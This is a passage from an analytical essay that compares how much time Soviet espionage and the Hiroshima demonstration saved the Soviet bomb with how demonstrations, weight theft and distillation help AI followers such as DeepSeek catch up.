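The agreement on roughly one to three years is weaker evidence than it looks. Historians read one another, and they may be drawn to 1951 as the year the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without Fuchs because its own design, RDS-2, was ready then. The committee's staff wrote five months before RDS-2 was tested, so they could not have based their estimate on it, but they had less information about the Soviet project than any of the historians.

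### What Fuchs told Michael Perrin

Fuchs knew better than any of these authors what he had given the Soviet Union. Michael Perrin, one of the heads of the British atomic programme, questioned him about it after his arrest became likely. Perrin had been among the first people in Britain to hear of the Soviet test. According to the London Review of Books, he was summoned by telephone to the American embassy on 10 September 1949, where a Pentagon official asked for a British aircraft to check the radioactivity that American aircraft had found.

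In *Klaus Fuchs's Confession to Michael Perrin, January 30, 1950*, Perrin's published record of their interview, Fuchs said he was extremely surprised by how soon the Soviet explosion came. He had not believed the Soviets could apply his information so quickly, or that they had the engineering and construction capacity to build large production plants in that time.

Fuchs was about to be prosecuted, so he had an obvious reason to play down the effect of his spying. But his explanation for why the early test surprised him was sensible. He had expected the production plants to take longest, and plutonium was in fact the last major constraint on the date of the test. If he was right about the plants and wrong only about how fast the Soviet state could build them, his surprise is evidence for the strength of the crash programme, but not much evidence about how long Soviet physicists would have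 needed to design a bomb without him.

Fuchs also didn't know about much of the Soviet effort, including how much uranium Soviet teams had found in Germany. So although he knew better than anyone what he had given Moscow, he was poorly placed to judge what Moscow could do with it.

### Forecasts made without knowing about the spies

Between 1945 and 1949 many Americans tried to predict when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and most of them expected it later than August 1949. They had to guess how much uranium the country had and how quickly it could build plants, and they disagreed about both, so the gap between their predictions and the actual date is not a reliable measure of the time that espionage saved.

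The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz made one of the better forecasts. In the 1946 book *One World or None*, they wrote that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years, according to Time's *World War III Preview*. That meant about 1951. They thought such a nation would not need stolen secrets, because there was no essential secret to steal. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, such a forecast had to account for a country's incentives, scientific talent, technological ability, starting point and access to uranium. Bethe and Seitz evidently assumed that a determined country could find enough uranium and that ordinary industrial capacity would be enough.

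Their forecast is close to an estimate for a country with the Demonstration and no spies, because they took it for granted that everyone now knew a bomb worked and had no idea that the Soviet Union had spies. But they gave a round number for industrial nations in general, and it could easily have been off by a year in either direction. Britain took longer than five years even with the help of Los Alamos veterans.

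Groves predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb. *Industrial Hubris* (Houghton, 2014) traces this figure to Groves's belief, encouraged by American businessmen, that Soviet industry could not support such a project. In May 1945 Groves telephoned G. W. Read, a senior official at DuPont, the chemical company that had built the Hanford plutonium plant. Read remembered DuPont's experience with an ammonia plant in Moscow, where the mechanics were so poor that they let the machinery pound itself to pieces. He thought the Soviets would not "live long enough" to build an atomic plant, even if they had the exact American blueprints.

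On 1 June, Groves attended a meeting at which four leading industrialists spoke to the committee advising on the bomb. Their estimates, which Houghton takes from the minutes, were less hopeless than Read's:

| Speaker | Plant | Estimated time for the Soviet Union | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter Carpenter, DuPont | Plutonium plant like Hanford | At least 4 or 5 years | It already had the basic plans |
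| George Bucher, Westinghouse | Electromagnetic separation | 9 months for a pilot plant, at least 3 years for full operation | It could use captured German specialists |
| James Rafferty, Union Carbide | Gaseous diffusion | At least 10 years, with 5 for the barrier alone | It lacked the basic American knowledge |

The fourth speaker, James White of Tennessee Eastman, gave no number of years but doubted that the Soviets could make equipment precise enough for a plant like his company's.

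Carpenter's forecast was close. The Soviet chemical plant delivered its first plutonium in February 1949, three years and eight months after the meeting. Groves had therefore heard a fairly good forecast for the plant that mattered most to the timing of the first bomb, yet he still estimated 20 years. His belief that the United States controlled most of the world's uranium presumably made him more confident.

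In June 1948 he went further, writing in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union would need at least a decade even if the United States had sent it the complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. He explained that the diffusion plant alone had required 12,000 construction drawings, and that the blueprints for the rest of the Oak Ridge site would cover about 500 acres. But Oak Ridge's plants enriched uranium, and a country making a plutonium bomb did not need them.

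Groves had therefore allowed for more successful spying than any real spy could have managed, and his forecast was still years too late, so espionage cannot explain his error. Houghton blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do everything the American way. That seems only partly right, since they followed the American way quite closely. Groves's larger mistake was to think that the Soviets could not make up for worse factories by giving the project priority, labour and their best engineers.

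American intelligence analysts relied less on such impressions. The 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* put the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable one at mid-1953. The analysts had few facts about the project, so they projected forward from those using American, British and Canadian experience. They had learned that the highest Soviet authority was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947, which would have made a late date seem more likely. They had also concluded that their earlier estimate of Soviet uranium reserves was too low, so they raised the number of bombs they expected.

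By July 1949 American intelligence had a fairly good idea of the Soviet uranium supply. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949) estimated that the Soviet Union had accumulated 1,325 to 2,150 tons of uranium oxide, containing roughly 1,100 to 1,800 tons of uranium. Russian mining figures and the oxide found in Germany suggest an actual total of about 1,750 tons, if half of the 1949 output had arrived by midyear. Even the low end of the American range was several times what the first two reactors needed, so the uranium shortage could hardly justify a date in 1953.

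The analysts thought mid-1950 possible because they had evidence of a finished chemical plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium. But they warned that they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to process in it, as the Americans had done during the war. In fact, the Soviet plant had been running since the end of 1948. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the CIA also knew that the Soviet Union could make heavy water on a large scale, but not that the Soviet bomb project had chosen to make its plutonium in a graphite reactor.

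Some officials doubted the official date. In 1947 the CIA obtained a bill of lading for three wagons of calcium bound for Elektrostal and concluded that the plant there was making uranium metal in quantity. The calcium factory had orders to produce 30 tons a month, which Lowenhaupt says was enough for 60 tons of uranium metal. At that rate, Elektrostal could have filled the production reactor in under three months, if it had the ore. Lowenhaupt says early findings like these encouraged the US Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test two years before anyone expected one.

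The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was less alert. According to the National Security Archive, its analysts were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, and about three weeks after the explosion. They had simply taken the date from the joint committee. Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the office had cut itself off from almost all of the defence and foreign policy establishment, and that its critics celebrated when it closed in 1950.

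The scientists' forecasts were not uniformly better. Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago reactor laboratory, told a reporter in 1948 that the Soviets would need until at least 1952 and that he would not be surprised if they took until 1970. Harold Agnew, who later directed Los Alamos, remembered the Soviet test as coming only a little earlier than he and his colleagues had expected (National Security Archive's *Interview with Harold Agnew*), although people tend to remember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were.

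The gap between a forecast and the test does not measure how many years espionage saved. The gap is about two years for Bethe and Seitz's forecast, almost four for the intelligence analysts' and about 16 for Groves's, and the same spies cannot have saved all three amounts. A forecaster who underestimated Soviet industry would have predicted too late a date even if Fuchs had passed on nothing. One who underestimated both the industry and the spies could not tell afterwards how much of the gap came from each error.

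A mistaken belief about when the Soviets learned of the bomb also made their speed hard to explain. The reviewer in the London Review of Books recalls that he and his colleagues thought Stalin had first heard of it from Truman at Potsdam, so they could not understand how the Soviets had been so quick.

The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written a month after Truman announced the Soviet test, dates the start of the Soviet project to 1943. Espionage contributed to that early start, but Kurchatov's laboratory was so small during the war that moving the start from 1945 to 1943 only partly explains why the bomb came sooner than expected.

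### Four possible dates for the first test

The published estimates of how much time espionage saved all assume that Hiroshima happened. Comparing espionage with the Demonstration also requires dates for the first Soviet test in histories without Hiroshima. The illustration below uses four dates, three of which are assumptions. The fourth, 1949.7, is the date of the actual test in late August 1949.

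| | Without espionage | With espionage | Years saved by espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the Demonstration | 1957.0 | 1955.0 | 2.0 |
| With the Demonstration | 1951.5 | 1949.7 | 1.8 |
| Years saved by the Demonstration | 5.5 | 5.3 | |

The Soviet Union has the German uranium in all four cases. It has the Smyth Report only in the two cases with the Demonstration, so any time the report saved counts as part of the Demonstration's effect.

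Each factor's saving depends on whether the other is present. Espionage saves 2.0 years without the Demonstration but 1.8 with it. Adding the savings that each factor would produce alone gives 7.5 years, although the two together save only 7.3. A fair way to divide the 7.3 years is to introduce the factors in both possible orders and average the results, a method that economists call the Shapley value:

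- Demonstration: (5.5 + 5.3) / 2 = 5.4 years
- Espionage: (2.0 + 1.8) / 2 = 1.9 years

The overlap could easily be larger, since spies can also report that a bomb works, which matters more without public proof. The two factors could also have saved more time together than the sum of their separate savings, because a stolen design saves more time when plutonium arrives sooner.

The difference between the two averages depends on only two of the four dates. The Demonstration's average exceeds that of espionage by *S* − *D*, where *S* is the date with espionage only and *D* is the date with the Demonstration only. Here that is 1955.0 − 1951.5 = 3.5 years. So the Demonstration has the larger average if a Soviet Union with spies and no Hiroshima would have tested a bomb later than one with Hiroshima and no spies.

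Some evidence supports a *D* of 1951.5, which is within Holloway's range and close to Bethe and Seitz's forecast. If Gordin's doubts are right and espionage saved no time after Hiroshima, *D* becomes 1949.7, and the averages become 6.3 years for the Demonstration and 1.0 for espionage. If *D* is late 1952, the averages become about 4.7 years for the Demonstration and 2.6 for espionage.

### Changing the date without a Demonstration

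The dates without a Demonstration are much weaker. The actual crash programme took about four years, so a test in 1955 with espionage implies that Stalin waited until about 1951 to start one. A test in 1957 without espionage implies the same wait, if a programme without spies takes almost six years. The example therefore assumes that his agents' reports would not have persuaded him to start any sooner.

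| Assumption about the crash programme | Neither factor | Espionage only | Demonstration's average saving | Espionage's average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts about 1951 with or without spies | 1957.0 | 1955.0 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Starts about 1948 with or without spies | 1954.0 | 1952.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Starts about 1954 with or without spies | 1960.0 | 1958.0 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| Spies persuade Stalin by the end of 1947 | 1957.0 | 1952.0 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
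| Spies persuade Stalin by autumn 1946 | 1957.0 | 1950.8 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Moving both dates together changes the Demonstration's share but not espionage's. Moving only the espionage date shifts credit between the two. If the spies could have persuaded Stalin within about a year, espionage gets the larger share.

The most plausible row depends on what would have happened in the United States. If the country had tested its bomb in New Mexico but never used or announced it, Beria might have doubted his agents' reports of its success for a while, but he is very unlikely to have done so until 1951. The last two rows therefore look more plausible than the first. The secret might have leaked anyway, because tens of thousands of people were leaving the Manhattan Project. If it had leaked widely by 1948, the second row would be more plausible.

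If the American project had instead failed or stopped before a test, Moscow's agents could have passed on only an unproven design, and Stalin would have had no American monopoly to fear. He might well have kept Kurchatov's project at laboratory scale into the 1950s. The estimate of 5.4 years for the Demonstration fits this scenario much better than one in which the Americans had a working bomb and kept it secret.

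## What a demonstrated capability gives AI followers

The demonstration at Hiroshima would have saved the Soviets the most time if Moscow would otherwise have kept doubting that a bomb could work. AI companies rarely leave their rivals in such doubt for long, because they have to show customers a new capability to sell it. Other developers often match the new model within months. This looks like an effect of the demonstration, but some may already have been building the same thing.

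### What could recur from August 1945

A company that sees a rival's method succeed can be more confident that its own investment won't be wasted, and it can concentrate on similar approaches. Its managers may also fear losing customers and investors to a better product, and they may pay extra to catch up quickly, as Stalin did.

The value of the proof depends on how much it costs to try. The Soviet Union had to open mines and build a reactor before it could learn whether it could make plutonium in quantity. An AI company that already has a strong model and enough chips can sometimes test a new way of training it for less than a million dollars, and at that price even a modest chance of success justifies the test. Proof should matter more for a project that needs a much larger model or a new data centre.

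In 2022, Ord warned against treating the history of the bomb as a guide to future technologies. He thought that a future technology might involve more companies, and perhaps open academic efforts, whereas the 1940s had competing national programmes. When more groups are working and more research is published, two groups are also more likely to reach the same idea independently.

The biggest difference from the bomb is that rivals can use a released AI model. After an atmospheric bomb test, other countries could analyse some of the fallout, but they couldn't try out the bomb. Developers with access to a rival's new model can ask it their own questions, find out where it fails and compare it with their own models on the same tests. Beria spent years suspecting that his agents' reports were a trap, whereas an AI developer can check many of a competitor's claims in an afternoon. Developers can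 also train on the model's answers, so a release may pass on some of the capability as well as prove that it exists.

### What OpenAI showed in September 2024

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a model called o1 and released an early version, o1-preview. Both are large language models, programs that generate text after training on enormous amounts of it. o1's new feature was a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that it writes out before giving an answer.

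OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed o1's improvement to reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error in which a program rewards a model's better attempts and adjusts the model to make such attempts more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o. The company also reported that o1's accuracy kept improving with more training and more time to work on each problem, and it published several complete chains of thought as examples.

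Rivals learned that the capability existed, roughly what kind of training had produced it, and that more compute (chips and computing time) would bring further gains, at least over the range OpenAI had tried. Stalin could not learn from Hiroshima what spending a second billion roubles would achieve.

OpenAI did not disclose the training algorithm, the data or exactly what it had rewarded. Without knowing what it had rewarded, rivals had to choose between rewarding only correct final answers, grading every intermediate step, and having the model search systematically through partial solutions. One result in the announcement might even have misled them. OpenAI had raised o1's score to 93 per cent by generating 1,000 answers to each problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function, and a reader could have taken this as a hint that training also needed a separate model to judge the answers.

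The company also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary generated by the model. It said it wanted to be able to monitor the unaltered reasoning for signs of problems such as manipulation, and did not want to show users unfiltered text. It also cited "competitive advantage". In October three of its researchers gave a talk, and the published summary, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), describes the training in equally general terms.

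The announcement date is an imperfect starting point. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) mentions that rumours about the models had circulated earlier under the codename "strawberry". A rival that believed them could have reacted before September, much as Stalin could have acted on his agents' reports before Hiroshima.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's announcement. It let anyone download the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and published a paper on the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes much more detail, which the company added later. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by the same team, came out in *Nature* in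 September 2025.

DeepSeek's researchers started from V3-Base, a large model that had been through general training on text but had no special training in reasoning. They trained it on problems with answers that a computer could check, such as mathematics with a known solution or code that had to pass a set of tests. For each problem the model produced 16 answers. A program gave each a reward for being correct and for following the required format, and then compared it with the others in its group:

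*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here *r* is the reward for one answer, and *A* determines how strongly training makes similar answers more or less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring format, and four of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so *A* is about 1.7 for each correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

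This explains why the starting model mattered so much. A model that solves a problem 15 per cent of the time has about a 93 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At 1 per cent, the chance falls to about 15 per cent, and most of the computing goes to waste. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, similarly says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the method works if the correct answer is already among the model's more likely guesses.

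After 10,400 rounds of this training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers made a more polished model, R1. They tidied up some of R1-Zero's solutions, trained V3-Base on them, and then alternated further reinforcement learning with training on selected answers.

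| Test | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1 as announced, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 version | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), % correct | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science), % correct | 73.3 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), rating | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |

The figures for o1 come from OpenAI, and the two companies ran the programming test differently. The mathematics scores may also overstate R1's ability, because DeepSeek collected training text up to July 2024, several months after the exam, and its filters could have missed reworded copies of the problems. On the 2025 exam, which came after R1's release, R1 scored 75 per cent and o1 scored 80. R1 was close to o1 in mathematics and programming, but on the science questions it scored below even o1-preview.

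### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's outputs?

In January 2025 journalists reported that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. If this is true, knowing that o1 worked helped DeepSeek less than having answers from o1 or another OpenAI model. The suspicion was plausible because DeepSeek's own experiments showed that training a small model on R1's answers worked much better than training it directly with reinforcement learning.

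In its exchanges with the *Nature* referees, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. The researchers concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned something from them indirectly, but say they did not include such material on purpose.

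DeepSeek has released only samples of its training data, so outsiders cannot check this directly. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but results from other laboratories that had tried to replicate the method suggested to him that it was good enough to work without OpenAI's examples.

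Tunstall's argument is better because it doesn't depend on trusting DeepSeek. It shows that DeepSeek could have done what it described, though not that it did. OpenAI's secrecy also supports DeepSeek's case. People who queried o1 received an answer and a summary, but not the chain of thought, which OpenAI had published for only a few examples. DeepSeek's researchers write that they took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was difficult to access from mainland China, though a determined company could presumably have got access through an intermediary.

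The denial also covers only reasoning examples. About a quarter of the 800,000 examples used to fine-tune R1 were of other kinds, such as writing, translation and factual questions, and DeepSeek reused some of these from an earlier model. If any came from OpenAI's models, the denial would still be true. Such examples could have made R1 a more pleasant assistant, but they are unlikely to explain its mathematical ability, because R1-Zero had already reached 77.9 per cent without them.

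On the published evidence, DeepSeek may have deliberately copied o1's reasoning, but R1 can be explained without it. DeepSeek probably got some indirect help from OpenAI's models through the web text it collected. It finished collecting that text before o1 came out, so the help would have come from earlier models and was unrelated to the September announcement.

### How much the announcement can explain

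The reinforcement learning itself was quick and cheap. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 more to train R1, a total of less than twelve days. It therefore had time to start the final training after 12 September and still finish by January. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $294,000, including the preparation of examples and assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. That figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American.

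OpenAI's announcement of o1 probably did not influence DeepSeek's main algorithm or its most expensive component, V3-Base. DeepSeek had already published the algorithm, including the comparison within groups of answers, in an early 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. V3-Base must also have been well under way by the time of the announcement, since DeepSeek stopped collecting text for it in July and released a finished model built on it in December. DeepSeek was competing with GPT-4o, so it would have wanted a better base model even if o1 had not existed.

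R1 could not exist before V3-Base, which may have been the last thing DeepSeek needed to build it. R1 arrived about a month after V3's public release. If V3-Base was the last requirement, the announcement brought R1 forward only if DeepSeek would otherwise have taken longer to start training V3-Base this way. It saved no time if the researchers had already planned to start immediately, and perhaps six months if they would otherwise have spent the first half of 2025 on something else. A saving of years is hard to believe, because they already had the algorithm and a trial cost little compared with the base model.

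The o1 announcement may have mattered more by helping DeepSeek's researchers persist. They first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, and neither made meaningful progress on the AIME. Longer answers only produced repetition. A team could reasonably have concluded that the idea did not work. If the researchers already knew about o1, they had good reason to attribute the failures to the models' size and try again with larger ones, as they did. They don't date these failures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the announcement came in time to encourage them.

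It is less clear that OpenAI's announcement narrowed DeepSeek's search. Early on, DeepSeek also tried grading the individual steps of a solution and searching through partial solutions, a technique that had worked for Go. Both were disappointing at scale. OpenAI had not revealed whether it used either method, so DeepSeek had to find out for itself whether they worked. Soviet readers of the Smyth Report got considerably more guidance, since they learned from it which methods of making fissile material had worked.

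One experiment could show that DeepSeek was already working on this method before o1. Its researchers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in August 2024. After about 10,000 updates it solved 22.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME, against 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own tuned version. *DeepSeek-R1* describes these experiments as "prior to the launch" of o1. Read literally, this means the method was working before OpenAI announced anything. But the paper mentions the date to show that the model could not have been trained on o1's reasoning, so it may mean only that Alibaba's model was older than o1. The researchers also tested the model on the 2025 exam, so some of the work came after o1's launch.

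R1 then served as a demonstration for others. American stock prices fell sharply when it came out, a sign of commercial alarm in the leader's country. Sun said that almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". We can't tell from this remark whether the proof or the instructions inspired that work, because DeepSeek showed that the capability was affordable and also published the method and the weights. Kambhampati told Science News that the company had "basically showed its hand". For later Followers, R1 was closer to Hiroshima and the Smyth Report combined, with the published weights as the equivalent of a working bomb.

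### What a lag measures

Researchers usually describe how far Followers are behind leaders as a lag, the time between a leader reaching a given score and a Follower reaching it. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag for open models, whose weights anyone can download, at about four months. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

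Such estimates of the lag depend on which model and test are used. In mathematics, R1 trailed OpenAI's September announcement by about four months but trailed the December version of o1 by only about one. In science, R1 had not yet matched o1-preview's score, so that lag was more than four months and still growing. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 got 30 per cent right and the December version of o1 got 47.

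Followers' lag is measured from the day a company publishes a result, but the company may have had the capability for months by then, so followers may be further behind its internal work than the public dates suggest. Publication is still the right starting point for measuring a demonstration effect, unless rumours or leaks came first.

Even an accurate lag doesn't measure how much time a demonstration saved. Suppose a leader shows a new capability in September and a follower matches it in January, a lag of four months. If the follower would otherwise have finished in February, the demonstration saved it one month. If it would not have tried for another two years, the demonstration saved it about two years.

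A very short lag can be evidence against a demonstration effect. If the work takes ten months and the follower finishes four months after the leader's announcement, the follower must have started six months before it. This reasoning applies to R1's base model, but not to R1's final training, which took less than two weeks.

Three physicists thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a week, evidently because all three were responding to the discovery of fission. Ord counts only two people, Leo Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who had the idea in the six years before news of fission came out. Someone who knew only the dates might mistake the three physicists' parallel work for imitation.

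AI developers shared many earlier discoveries. By 2022 researchers had published evidence that language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, and reinforcement learning was already a standard way to finish training a model. Alibaba's team released a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, before the end of 2024. It scored 50 per cent on the 2024 AIME in DeepSeek's comparison, slightly better than o1-preview. Two Chinese companies produced reasoning models within about four months, and the timing could mean either that both reacted to OpenAI or that the method was becoming obvious to everyone.

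### An AI equivalent of the August 1945 decree

The argument that the demonstration sped up the Soviet bomb rests on how the Soviet state's actions changed between May and August 1945. The modest request for staff in May matters as much as the August decree, because without it the decree could be read as the next step in an existing plan.

To show a similar effect in AI, a historian would need a company's internal records from before and after a release. The most useful would be budgets, allocations of chips and staff, and dated research plans. If a company had assigned 20 chips to reasoning in August and 500 in October, and a memo gave o1 as the reason, that would be strong evidence. If it had already approved the 500 in July, a model it released in January would not be evidence that the announcement had any effect, however closely the model resembled o1. Records of which approaches a company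 dropped would also help, since a demonstration that narrows the search should lead Followers to abandon the alternatives.

The records would still need careful reading because they may not show why plans changed. Stalin's decree did not mention Hiroshima, and a company might also change its plans because a new base model was ready or more chips had arrived. Comparing several companies would help, especially if some had started on reasoning before September and others had not. Recollections are less reliable because DeepSeek has an interest in presenting R1 as its own discovery, as Soviet physicists did with the bomb, and OpenAI has an interest in presenting it as derivative.

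No such record from DeepSeek appears to be public. The dated log of the Qwen2-Math-7B experiment would be a good start. If the experiment began in August 2024, DeepSeek did not need to learn from OpenAI that reinforcement learning could improve reasoning. But Kurchatov also had a laboratory and a research plan before Hiroshima, and afterwards he gained the means to carry out the plan. It would therefore be just as useful to know when DeepSeek decided to try the method on its largest model, and whether it had already reserved the 512 chips by 11 September.

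## What theft, copied outputs and chips change for AI followers

OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave rivals proof that its method worked and a few hints about how. A rival that wants more can steal a company's files or collect its models' answers in bulk. Either could save a Follower more time than espionage saved the Soviet Union, because an AI company's finished product is easy to copy. Soviet spies passed on thousands of pages but almost no fissile material. Ord lists uranium samples that Alan Nunn May handed over, but the uranium-235 weighed less than a milligram. The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, whereas a thief who copies a trained AI model's files doesn't have to repeat the training.

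| What the Follower obtains | What it still has to supply | Nearest equivalent in the atomic projects |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas, code and data-centre designs | Chips, data, training and skilled staff | The papers from Fuchs and other spies |
| Answers from the leader's model | A capable model of its own, and chips to train and run it | Fallout from another country's test |
| Weights | Chips to run the model | A finished bomb |

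### The files Linwei Ding took from Google

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, in this case stealing them to benefit the Chinese government. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded the stolen files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's list of stolen secrets does not include model weights or training methods, so what Ding took was closer to drawings of an enrichment plant than to Fuchs's description of the bomb.

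The department says he took more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets, though the 105 may be documents rather than pages. If the 14,000 figure is right, one engineer copied more pages than all the Soviet atomic spies combined, who are often credited with about 10,000. But page counts are an even worse guide to the time saved when a thief can copy a whole folder at once.

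While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu, and he then founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document from November 2023 about Google's platform of ten thousand chips: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Replicating it would still have taken thousands of chips, a data centre and people who knew how to run one. The Soviet state could supply the factories and labour it needed to use its stolen papers. Ding does not seem to have had a comparable backer, and his lawyers told the court that Zhisuan is defunct.

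On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stand, although he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). The sanctions don't prove that anyone in China used the files.

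Chhabria's August ruling, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, includes the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but at sentencing on 1 September he spoke of a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Perhaps the copying was systematic and the attempt to profit from it was feeble. The defence argued at trial that nobody had shown any commercial use of the material. The jury could convict without such proof, so the verdict doesn't establish whether the theft saved any developer time.

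Ding may not be typical, because investigators are more likely to catch a careless thief. Prosecutors alleged that he had an intern use his identification card to make him appear to be at the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China. The most useful atomic spies were harder to find. Theodore Hall and Oscar Seborer stayed unknown to the public for decades, so a list of AI thefts compiled in 2026 is probably missing some of the important ones.

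Companies can also legally get much of what Ding took by hiring the people who built it, whereas the Soviet Union could not recruit openly from Los Alamos. New employees bring tacit knowledge too, which may be worth more than their old employer's documents.

### What a thief could do with stolen weights

Stealing weights would save a Follower much more work than stealing designs. DeepSeek, for example, publishes the weights of its R1 model, so anyone can download them and have the finished model without gathering data, training a base model or running reinforcement learning. The 671 billion weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary portable drive. But the model is too large for a home computer, and even one copy needs several data-centre chips to run at a useful speed.

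In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. No one had to break into Meta, since many outsiders already had a copy. Stealing weights that a company keeps on its own machines should be harder. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described 38 ways to attempt it and concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states would take years of further investment.

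When someone steals a company's model weights, the company still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft. If it does notice, it has reasons to keep quiet. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how often weights are stolen.

How much time a theft saves depends on how far behind the thief was. If a Follower would have matched a new model four months after its release, stealing the weights on release day saves four months. Stealing them three months before release saves seven. A company or government that could not have trained such a model at all can save years.

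Stealing a model's weights gives a Follower that model, but not the ability to make the next one. KB-11's staff gained the skills to build a better bomb by repeating the American work, but people who only run a stolen model learn much less. They can still train it further and ask it as many questions as their chips allow. They can also see all of its reasoning, including what the owner hides from customers. A Follower with the weights can therefore copy the model's outputs without fake accounts, and no one can cut it off.

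### Copying a model through its answers

A developer without the weights of a rival's model can still ask it questions, collect the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. Developers call this distillation. The weaker model usually learns more when the answers include the stronger model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accepts that distillation is widely used and legitimate. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its Claude models through fraudulent accounts and against its terms of service.

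In 2026, American companies and officials repeatedly accused Chinese AI companies of distilling US models. A joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026 describes distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' AI strategy. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports OpenAI's allegation against Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds details of that allegation and reports a later one from anonymous sources. The largest figure comes from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's report.

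| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Millions of exchanges since at least late 2024 |
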